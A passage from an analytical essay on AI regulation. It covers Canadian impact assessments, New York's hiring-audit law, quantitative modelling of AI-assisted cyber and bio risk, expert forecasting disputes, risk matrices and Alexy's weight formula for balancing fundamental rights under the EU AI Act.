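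The strength of the Canadian approach is that others can see these choices. A department completes the assessment when it starts designing a system and again before using it, publishes the final results, and must be ready to provide documents supporting its answers. Under the draft amendments, outside experts would review the assessment as well as the system. A tenants' group that disagreed with a "moderate" rating could find the rating and explain its objection. If an official had decided without a formal assessment that the system needed no human involvement, the group might have nothing to read.

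But readers can still misunderstand the scores. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* place one employment insurance project at Level 2 with a score of 27 and another at Level 1 with a score of 30. The tool has changed over time, and an earlier Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat version had a maximum of 126 points, so a score means little unless readers know which version produced it. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials who run the tool call it a work in progress.

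### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and genders. This requirement is formal and numeric, but the law sets no pass mark, so no number decides whether a tool is acceptable.

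Under a common rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool advanced 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio would be 76%. An employer could publish this result and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, though it might be sued for discrimination.

*Null Compliance* (2024) studied whether employers obeyed. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might, and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct errors. Only 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city's jurisdiction at the time. Among these, the students found audits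 from 14 (about 5%) and notices from 12 (about 4%).

A later search had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. City officials had narrowed the law during drafting to cover only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers had broad discretion to decide whether their tools met this description, and some claimed that theirs didn't, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. If an employer hadn't published an audit, applicants couldn't tell from its website whether it used no such tool, sincerely believed that the law didn't cover its tool, or was breaking the law.

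This discretion also makes the published audits less informative. Consumer Reports notes that most of them showed no breach of the 80% rule of thumb. But an employer that received a bad result could decide that a person made its hiring decisions, so it had nothing to publish. The good results may therefore come from an unrepresentative group of employers.

The city's enforcement didn't make up for this. New York State's comptroller audited the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In the audit, published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Among 32 companies, the city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors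 found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The department relied heavily on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. This made it hardest to find the employers that most needed checking. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

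More inspectors would help, but New York's law also left the most important judgement unrecorded. It specified what an audit had to measure but let employers decide privately that they didn't need one. The AI Act, by contrast, has a separate set of rules for systems that operate in sensitive areas but don't pose a significant risk, as Gil Gasiola notes, so a provider that escapes the high-risk duties still has some obligations. New York could have required employers to file a short statement of why the law didn't cover their tools. Some would have filed misleading statements, but inspectors would have had a list of tools to check.

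## Can AI risk be measured well enough for a threshold to decide?

A regulator can lack a reliable way to tell which side of a risk limit a model is on, even if it fixes the limit in advance and keeps a careful record of every decision. The EU's code of practice for providers of the most advanced models asks them to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts haven't agreed on any. A threshold can settle a case fairly only if the likely error in the risk estimate is smaller than the distance between the estimate and the limit.

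### Building an estimate step by step

SaferAI, the organisation that graded companies' safety frameworks, has proposed a six-step method for turning test results into an estimate of harm (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). A regulator could apply it to Tern, the invented model that scored 52 on a hacking test.

The regulator first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues' lists for cyberattacks would give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible ones that resemble past attacks. Suppose the regulator picks ransomware attacks by criminal gangs on small firms. The gangs break into a firm's computers, lock its files and demand money to unlock them.

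Next, the regulator divides the scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. Expected harm is the number of attempts (*N*), times the chance of success (*P*), times the harm per success (*h*):

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

A ransomware attack succeeds only if every step in it does, so *P* is itself a product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have. Multiplying the chances would be wrong for alternative ways of completing the same step. If a deceptive email works 20% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 10% of the time, a gang that independently tries both gets in 28% of the time, because it fails only when both fail (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72).

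The third step is to set a baseline, the harm to expect without AI. Assessors take it from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews the figures. To check whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

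The fourth step is to choose indicators of what the AI model can do. Murray and colleagues use scores on standard tests, which are cheap to repeat for each new model. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. It is needed because a test score doesn't measure how many firms will lose their files. An expert might estimate, for example, how likely a gang is to break in if a particular test task is the hardest its AI model can solve. For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

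Suppose they expect Tern to attract more gangs and make it easier to break in, without affecting the later steps:

| | Without AI | With Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $90 million |

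Tern therefore adds $40 million a year. In the last step, called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

### Changing one probability

If the regulator allows a model to add at most $50 million of expected harm a year, Tern passes. But the experts thought the chance that a gang using Tern spreads through the network could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The same model adds $22 million at 40% and passes, but adds $58 million at 60% and fails.

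The other two steps are also uncertain. Suppose the chance of breaking in is plausibly 24–36% and the chance of locking the files is 40–60%, with every value within each range equally likely. Tern then exceeds the limit in about 28% of simulated cases, while the average added harm is still $40 million. Tern passes if the rule applies to the average, but fails if the rule requires 90% confidence that the harm stays below the limit. Somebody has to choose between these rules, and that choice can matter as much as the $50 million limit.

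The 28% figure also depends on the assumption that errors in the three probabilities are unrelated. Experts who underestimate Tern's skill at one step have probably underestimated it at the others. If the three probabilities always rose and fell together, Tern would exceed the limit in about 41% of cases. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat such quantities as independent, though an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting this requires an estimate of how each pair of quantities is related, and ten quantities form 45 pairs.

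Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. A set of scenarios also leaves out attacks that nobody thought to include, so some participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper regarded many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason to restrict a model, but a model could still be unsafe if its lower bound is under the limit.

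### What the formula gives for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the expected-harm formula to real AI models. They began with an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten kinds of attack, then made assumptions about how much a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would increase the number of attacks and their chance of success.

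The table shows the harm such a model would add each year under different forms of access. The three columns correspond to the low, central and high estimates of what cybercrime costs now.

| Who can use the model | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
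| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point. They borrow the figure from a California law, which applies it to the damage from a single incident. The estimated yearly damage from public access exceeds $1 billion even in the low column, so this result seems to hold despite a tenfold uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime.

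But the columns vary only that one cost. Every other input is the authors' assumption, including how well vetting keeps criminals out. To bring the central estimate down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open online access gives them, and nobody has shown that a real vetting system achieves this.

The total is also a poor guide to which models need restricting. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, scams and other common crimes that take little skill. Under the same assumptions, a model that had never completed the authors' main hacking test would still add $49.9 billion. A limit of $1 billion would therefore restrict much weaker models too, and the test result would hardly affect which models were restricted.

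The calculation also ignores defenders' use of AI. If that use prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge another discrepancy. They set the success rate for serious attacks on large companies at 60% because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six out of ten attempts. Multiplying the estimated probabilities of the separate steps gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much. Using the lower figure would cut the total by roughly $15 billion. That wouldn't change the verdict on public access, but an error that large could put the estimate on the wrong side of most limits set near it.

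The minimum standard they propose for cyber risk would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack, a 32-step intrusion into a company network, within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, and GPT-5.5 then did it twice in ten attempts. The standard doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and because outsiders could repeat the test, it is much easier to check than a forecast of damage.

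The statistical rule needs work, however. The standard applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. With the chosen formula, a single success always meets this condition, so one lucky run could still trigger the standard. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would also have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, in which case the standard would not apply.

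### Biological weapons and AI research

Anterola and colleagues couldn't propose a figure for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks have been too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often those attempts succeed, or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate each stage, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

The available tests also cover the wrong stages. AI models now do very well on questions about planning, while much of the difficulty lies in practical laboratory work and in delivering a weapon. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a large improvement at one stage can have a limited effect. If AI raised the chance of producing a sound plan from 50% to 100%, the overall chance would only double, and it would stay very low if the later stages almost always failed. Anterola and colleagues warn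 against relying on this, because better design software and automated laboratories are making the practical stages easier. A useful threshold would need a test that covers every stage, that other groups have validated, and that current models don't already pass easily, but Anterola and colleagues found no such test.

A model would cross the minimum standard for automating AI research if a company's AI progress ran at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues derived this from the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal rate of progress, which over a year gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for several months. If "several" means three, the company makes fifteen months of progress in three months, which is also one extra year.

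One measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times as fast as the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year. Comparing Mythos Preview with the more recent Opus 4.6 would give a ratio of 3.29, but over only two months.

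The measurement is good enough to decide this case, since Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach a ratio of five, and no plausible misreading of the scores is large enough to close that gap. A company could still lower its ratio by delaying a release, because the same gain would be spread over more days. The ratio also rises with faster progress, whether that comes from automated research or from buying more computers. Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress calls for more caution whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but the ratio is the standard least like a limit on harm, even though it is the easiest to measure.

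### How far experts agree

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the six-step method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, because each scenario can require dozens of estimates from every expert.

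The experts disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about amounts grew as the test tasks became harder. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some whose estimates were far from the rest of the group's gave wide ranges, as they should, but others equally far away gave narrow ones.

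To cover more scenarios, the team also prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' figures. But some of its amounts were up to 70% lower, and because the formula multiplies the probabilities and amounts, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. If a limit fell in that gap, the AI model being assessed would pass on one panel's figures and fail on the other's. The team recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

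*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that panels of AI models gave accurate estimates on related questions whose answers were known. The spread of a panel's final answers only partly reflected how uncertain they were, so close agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its estimate is right. For the risks that regulators care about most, there are no known answers to check the estimates against. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates are somewhat circular, since the models that produce them resemble those whose danger is being estimated.

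Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. Roger Cooke, a risk analysis specialist, developed a method in which experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and those who do well are given more weight. Across many such panels, most experts were overconfident, with the truth falling outside their ranges much more often than they expected.

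In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, about threats to humanity, including AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

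Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved. The median specialist expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. In a follow-up published that year, the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term danger. The results so far therefore can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth, but they suggest that a good general forecasting record does little to prevent people from underestimating AI progress.

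### Refusing to use a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past event is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use the laws of physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory describes how societies and advanced AI will behave. The third is personal judgement, which in their view is no more reliable when expressed as a percentage.

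They also doubt that a good forecasting record shows someone can estimate the probability of very rare events. A common scoring method penalises forecasters by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Compared with giving the true probability, forecasting 60% when it is 50% adds 0.01 points to the average penalty. Forecasting 1% when it is 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 points, despite overstating the risk a hundredfold. A forecaster could overstate rare risks this much throughout a career and still rank among the best.

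Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor make the political argument that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained guess isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

People who favour estimates reply that a regulator who refuses to give a probability still acts on one. Suppose a $40 million safeguard would prevent a possible disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. A regulator who rejects it as too expensive is behaving as though the chance of disaster were below 0.4%.

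This reply is correct about the hidden estimate, but it doesn't make anybody's stated estimate reliable. It also shows that some decisions need little precision. In the example, the regulator only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.4%. If serious estimates run from 1% to 10%, the safeguard is worth buying whichever estimate is right, and the regulator can apply a numeric threshold. But if they run from 0.01% to 10%, people have to choose how cautious to be, and averaging the estimates would only obscure that choice.

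Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for extinction and nearly as strong for biological attacks. It is weaker for ransomware, because gangs attack thousands of firms a year and leave records of the attacks. Estimates of AI's contribution to these attacks are still poor, but better data could improve them.

### Why words do not solve the problem

An organisation that distrusts numbers may rate risks in words, often with a risk matrix. This is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as "low" or "high" in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

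Even a very simple matrix can produce the error. Suppose a company rates a risk's yearly probability "high" if it is above 50%, and its damage "high" if it is above $50 million. The company rates the risk high overall if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| | Yearly chance | Damage | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leak | 60% | $10 million | Medium | $6 million |
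| Factory shutdown | 45% | $45 million | Low | $20.25 million |

The company would deal with the data leak first, although the shutdown has more than three times the expected harm. Wanting to avoid the worst accidents wouldn't justify this order either, since the shutdown is also the more damaging event.

Mistakes of this kind can be systematic. More severe events are often less likely, and Cox describes a case in which every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so choosing between them at random would be better than following the ratings. On the company's scale, this could happen if the chance of an event started at 75% and fell by one percentage point for each extra million dollars of damage. An event that costs $20 million would have a 55% chance, a medium rating and an expected harm of $11 million. One that costs $30 million would have a 45% chance, a low rating and an expected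 harm of $13.5 million.

A finer grid reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, because each cell still groups different risks together. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (e.g. less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Verbal estimates without a grid have a different weakness because they are hard to disprove. If a company predicts that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any later figure fits the prediction. Murray and colleagues contrast this with a prediction that damage will rise tenfold. If damage then stays flat, the assessors know that something in their risk model was wrong.

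Vague wording can also make a threshold impossible to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that its threshold for novel biological weapons, read literally, described help that many models already gave. The company said this reading didn't match the danger it had in mind. Replacing the word "significant" in the threshold with a percentage would have exposed the problem earlier, but the right percentage would still have been unknown.

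### Evidence that would settle the question

Better incident data would help most with cyberattacks. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped find or exploit a flaw, even when other sources confirm that it did. If police and security firms recorded this consistently, assessors could compare their predictions with events. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per ransomware gang once AI models can complete every task in BountyBench, the hacking test. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice, so its absence would count against the risk model.

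AI's effect will be hard to isolate by comparing attacks with and without it, because attackers, defenders and AI models all change at the same time and ransom payments vary widely from year to year. As criminals come to use AI routinely, attacks without it will become too rare to serve as a baseline. Researchers would then have to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without AI.

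Researchers can also use such trials to score forecasts without waiting for a disaster. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before trials begin and compare them with the results. If about nine in ten results fell within experts' 90% ranges, a regulator could give more weight to the same experts' estimates on similar questions. The regulator would have much less reason to trust their estimates of quantities that no trial measures, such as how many criminals will attempt an attack. There are hardly any biological weapons incidents to learn from, so trials of harmless substitute tasks may be the best evidence available on that risk.

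A regulator could also compare estimates from two independent panels, as it might compare assessors' views of the same safety plan. Agreement wouldn't prove the panels were right, because both could make the same mistake. It would be even weaker evidence if both panels consisted of AI models trained on similar data.

Two panels can also disagree about the amount of harm but agree about what to do. Jackson and colleagues note that risk models with very different estimates of yearly damage may rank the same safeguards in the same order. A regulator could require the best safeguard without knowing the exact risk, but it couldn't say whether that safeguard was enough.

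A regulator could let the limit settle a case only when both panels' full ranges fall on the same side of it. Ranges of $5–20 million and $10–35 million would clear Tern under the $50 million limit. If the second range were $10–70 million, people would have to decide and explain why they trusted one panel's figures more than the other's.

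## Can conflicting rights be weighed with numbers?

Assessors can estimate the damage from ransomware by adding up firms' losses in dollars. They have no such unit for the harm to people whom a camera system tracks without cause, or to women whose job applications a program ranks below men's. The AI Act covers these harms because its definition of risk applies to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

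In its 2021 assessment of the Act's likely effects, the European Commission said it couldn't quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). Courts do put a price on some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, EU judges awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensates one person for one transfer, and a regulator can't use it to work out how much surveillance a given fall in crime would justify.

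### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy's *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) sets out a formula for the balancing step of the proportionality test. He was answering critics such as Jürgen Habermas, who held that judges weigh rights either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit.

Alexy starts with an easy case, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with producers' freedom to pursue their profession. The health risks of smoking were a serious reason for the warnings, so the court called the outcome obvious. Alexy thinks people can grade many other conflicts as light, moderate or serious in the same way, and he scores these grades 1, 2 and 4.

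The full formula compares three factors on each side:

concrete weight = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

*I* is the intensity of the interference, meaning how badly the measure affects the right it restricts, or how badly the competing right or public interest would suffer without the measure. *W* is the abstract weight, meaning how important each right or interest is in general, apart from the case. *R* is the reliability of the evidence, which scores 1 if reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the restricted right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified.

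Suppose the police are looking for a man who has stabbed several strangers, and want to scan every face in a railway station for a month. An assessor might grade the conflict like this:

| | Travellers' privacy | Public safety |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of interference | Serious: 4 | Serious: 4 |
| Abstract weight | Moderate: 2 | Moderate: 2 |
| Reliability of the evidence | Reliable: 1 | Plausible: ½ |
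| Product | 8 | 4 |

The scan would certainly intrude on travellers, but the police have only plausible evidence that the man uses this station and that the system would recognise him. The result is 8/4, or 2, so privacy prevails and the police may not scan.

Suppose an official persuades the assessor that the intrusion is only moderate because the system deletes every face that doesn't match. The score for intensity falls from 4 to 2, the product for privacy falls from 8 to 4, and the result is exactly 1, a tie. The police could also have produced a tie by finding reliable evidence that the man used the station, or by arguing that public safety deserves an abstract weight of 4 because lives are at stake.

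Alexy says that balancing does not determine a result when there is a tie. The decision is then a matter of discretion, which he considers very important for dividing power between constitutional courts and legislatures. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that a restriction survives a tie because, under the common definition, an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs its aim. A court would therefore allow the scanning if the legislature had authorised it. Under ACA-Europe's stricter wording, which requires the benefit to exceed the harm, the court would have to stop it.

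Ties are common because the scale is coarse. If the abstract weights and the evidence are equal on both sides, three of the nine possible pairs of grades are ties. Alexy also describes a scale with nine grades, from very trivial to very serious, on which 9 of the 81 pairs are ties. He doubts that anyone could use a finer scale, since nobody would know what "seriously slightly moderate" meant.

### How the scores affect the result

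Alexy doesn't think judges can measure rights on a continuous scale. He uses the numbers only to illustrate how the grades fit together. If the intensities were the only factors, the same right would win under any rising set of scores. But once the formula multiplies them by other factors, the spacing between the scores matters. If light, moderate and serious scored 1, 2 and 3, the moderate intrusion at the station would give 2/(3 × ½), or about 1.33. Privacy would then win instead of tying, even though the grades were the same.

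Alexy doubles the score at each step because he thinks a right's power to resist should grow faster than the interference with it. In his example, a court sentences somebody to life in prison for dropping a cigar stub in the street. Doubling across nine grades gives freedom a concrete weight of 256, while scoring the grades 1 to 9 and subtracting one side from the other gives only 8. The larger figure better expresses how outrageous the sentence would be, but it comes from a moral view about rights, not from observation.

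The formula can also reveal a grade that a court has left unstated. The German court upheld a ban on cannabis although it rated the evidence for the ban's necessity as only "maintainable", which scores ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the case for the ban could score no more than 4 × ½, or 2. Assuming equal abstract weights, Alexy concludes that the court can't have regarded the ban as more than a moderate interference with liberty. Somebody who thinks that criminal punishment is a serious interference can then challenge that grade.

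The same arithmetic would limit an AI regulator that acted on weak evidence. With equal abstract weights, plausible evidence of a serious danger would justify at most a moderate burden on a company, and evidence that was merely not evidently false would justify only a light one. If the regulator instead gave human life an abstract weight of 4 and the freedom to conduct a business a weight of 1, even the weakest evidence of a serious danger to life would tie with a serious burden, so the burden could stand.

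The formula's caution therefore depends largely on abstract weight. In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre defends abstract weight as a default priority between principles that doesn't depend on how severely a measure affects them in a particular case. Alexy gives the right to life priority over the general freedom to act, which few people would dispute. It is much harder to say whether privacy has priority over equality or free speech.

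### Applying the formula to the AI Act

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the formula to check whether an AI system is in the right risk category. The paper is based on drafts of the AI Act, which sorted systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, mainly by area of use.

They object that this settles the balance between rights in advance and treats rights like technical standards that a product either meets or doesn't. The rules could then be too strict for a careful use of a system and too lenient for a careless one. They also want to define "grossly disproportionate", the central phrase in the ALARP principle. Cost–benefit analysis usually relies on market prices, which they consider unsuitable for fundamental rights.

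Their method begins with a concrete scenario and four groups of facts, which they take from research on climate risk. In one example, a criminal court uses software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend:

- Hazards are sources of harm, such as outdated training data or a program whose reasoning nobody can follow.
- Exposure covers the people and values that could suffer, including defendants, equality and the right to a defence.
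- Vulnerability is what makes harm more likely or worse, such as a defendant's poverty or a judge's poor understanding of data.
- Responses are existing protections, such as human oversight or a rule against using postcodes that reveal ethnicity.

Assessors then consider how these facts interact. Biased data is more dangerous in a program that nobody can inspect, because lawyers are less likely to discover the bias. The same software could therefore belong in different categories in two courts. This usefully supplements Alexy's formula, which needs a grade for intensity but includes no list of facts to base it on.

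The assessors categorise the scenario with a risk matrix, a type of grid whose faults Cox demonstrated. In this one, a "serious" harm goes from minimal to high risk when its probability passes 20%. Novelli and colleagues accept that other people might fill in the cells differently.

The weight formula is then applied to the regulation itself to check the category. The top of the fraction is how much the category's restrictions interfere with the system's purpose. Unacceptable risk, which means a ban, scores 16, high risk 4, limited risk 2 and minimal risk 1. The bottom is the importance of the right that the restrictions protect, also scored 16, 4, 2 or 1. Each side also has an abstract weight. Novelli and colleagues suggest keeping the category if the result is between 1 and 4. A higher result suggests that the restrictions are too strict, and a lower one that they are too weak.

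In their example, the software serves public safety, which has an abstract weight of 4. The competing principle, criminal culpability, has an abstract weight of 4 and a concrete importance of 4. The result for a ban is (16 × 4)/(4 × 4), or 4, so the ban just passes. If the assessors lowered the concrete importance of culpability to 2, the result would be 8 and they would have to reconsider the ban.

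But the high-risk category also passes, because the original grades give (4 × 4)/(4 × 4), or 1. The assessors therefore can't use the check to decide whether to ban the software or allow it with safeguards, the decision that matters most to its developer and to defendants. Alexy's own rule would reject the ban, because the restricted interest prevails whenever the result is above 1. The wider range is a sensible way to express gross disproportion, but someone had to choose its limit.

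Novelli and colleagues also leave out Alexy's reliability factor to keep the explanation simple, but including it could change the outcome. If the evidence of harm to defendants were only plausible and the evidence on safety were reliable, the ban would score 8 and fail.

They accept that nobody can fix compulsory values for EU rights in advance, and they don't claim to have measured the value of a right themselves. They note that attempts to rank these rights strictly have failed. They think a quantitative method could still help officials avoid large imbalances, and that assessors could compare the same factors without numbers. Under their proposal, the Commission might set the abstract weights and national authorities would assess particular cases. This would at least stop each company from choosing weights that suited its own product.

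### Whether rights share a scale

Alexy argues that judges can weigh privacy against safety by comparing how important each is under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. This gives them a common point of view, and the three grades give them a scale. He is replying to the common objection that privacy and safety are too different to compare.

His main example is a dispute about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It found that "born Murderer" was part of a running joke about surnames and did at most moderate harm to the officer's rights, so the phrase couldn't justify damages. "Cripple" was humiliating and did serious harm, and the court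 saw no flaw in awarding damages for it.

The case shows that judges can compare speech with personal dignity and give reasons that others can follow. It supports ranking one insult as worse than another. It gives much less support to multiplication, because nothing in the judgment establishes that a serious harm is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one. Gasiola and colleagues also think assessors can rank the severity of interferences with rights without a unit of measurement. They suggest inferring an order from court decisions over time, perhaps with a few broad grades.

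According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, Alexy's theory only partly fits the German court's decisions, and fits badly where the court strikes down a statute. The court's practice may therefore be sound even if his formula is not, but the formula can't rely fully on the court's authority.

### Whether the figures only restate a judgement

*Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* warns that people could choose numbers that give the result they want and ignore opposing arguments. The station example supports this warning, since an official could turn a prohibition into a tie by changing "serious" to "moderate". The paper also objects that three factors are too few to capture a conflict between human rights.

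Alexy agrees that the real premises are judgements, but says that legal reasoning without numbers depends on judgements too. A judge who applies a rule against murder has to decide whether the facts amount to murder, and logic can't settle that. The formula shows which judgements the result depends on and how they fit together. This is a good answer to Habermas, because a judge who gives reasons for each grade isn't deciding arbitrarily. But the calculation doesn't check the judge's views against anything independent, as some might have hoped.

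Even the probability of a rights violation, which sounds more objective than its severity, depends on how the event is described. Suppose the station has 50,000 travellers a day and the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them as the suspect. The police could truthfully report a 0.01% chance of error per scan, while a civil liberties group could just as truthfully report about five wrongly flagged people a day and an over 99% chance of at least one error each day.

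Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing the interpretation that leads to lighter regulation. They note that a company could even limit the data it collects, then treat the lack of recorded harm as a zero probability of harm. They recommend that assessors report estimates under several interpretations. For the station, this would mean publishing both the rate per scan and the number of people wrongly flagged per day.

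### Whether rights become tradeable

The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis makes a more fundamental objection in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* He calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity, and urges courts to discuss the moral issues openly. In his essay *Total Freedom*, he argues that balancing puts human rights on a par with other interests and so denies what is distinctive about them. Grégoire Webber similarly objects in *The Negotiable Constitution* that balancing turns moral and political questions about the limits of a right into technical questions about weight.

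In the station case, Tsakyrakis would presumably ask whether the police may treat thousands of innocent people as possible suspects at all. Under the formula, this question can only be a reason to grade the intrusion as serious, and a sufficiently serious threat to safety can receive an equal grade.

Alexy believes that balancing can set firm limits. In the *Titanic* case, he would go further than the court and call the public humiliation of a disabled man an extraordinarily serious violation, which almost nothing could justify. Doubling the scores strengthens such a limit when the opposing reason is weak. It gives no protection when the opposing reason is just as grave, because equal scores tie, however high. Police who cite terrorism or murder can often claim the highest grade for their reasons.

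In *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*, published by Law and Other Things, a critic of Tsakyrakis accepts that some kinds of balancing are objectionable but denies that proportionality requires them. The necessity step can protect a right without weighing. If detectives could find the suspect by watching his home, a court could reject the station scan without deciding how much privacy is worth.

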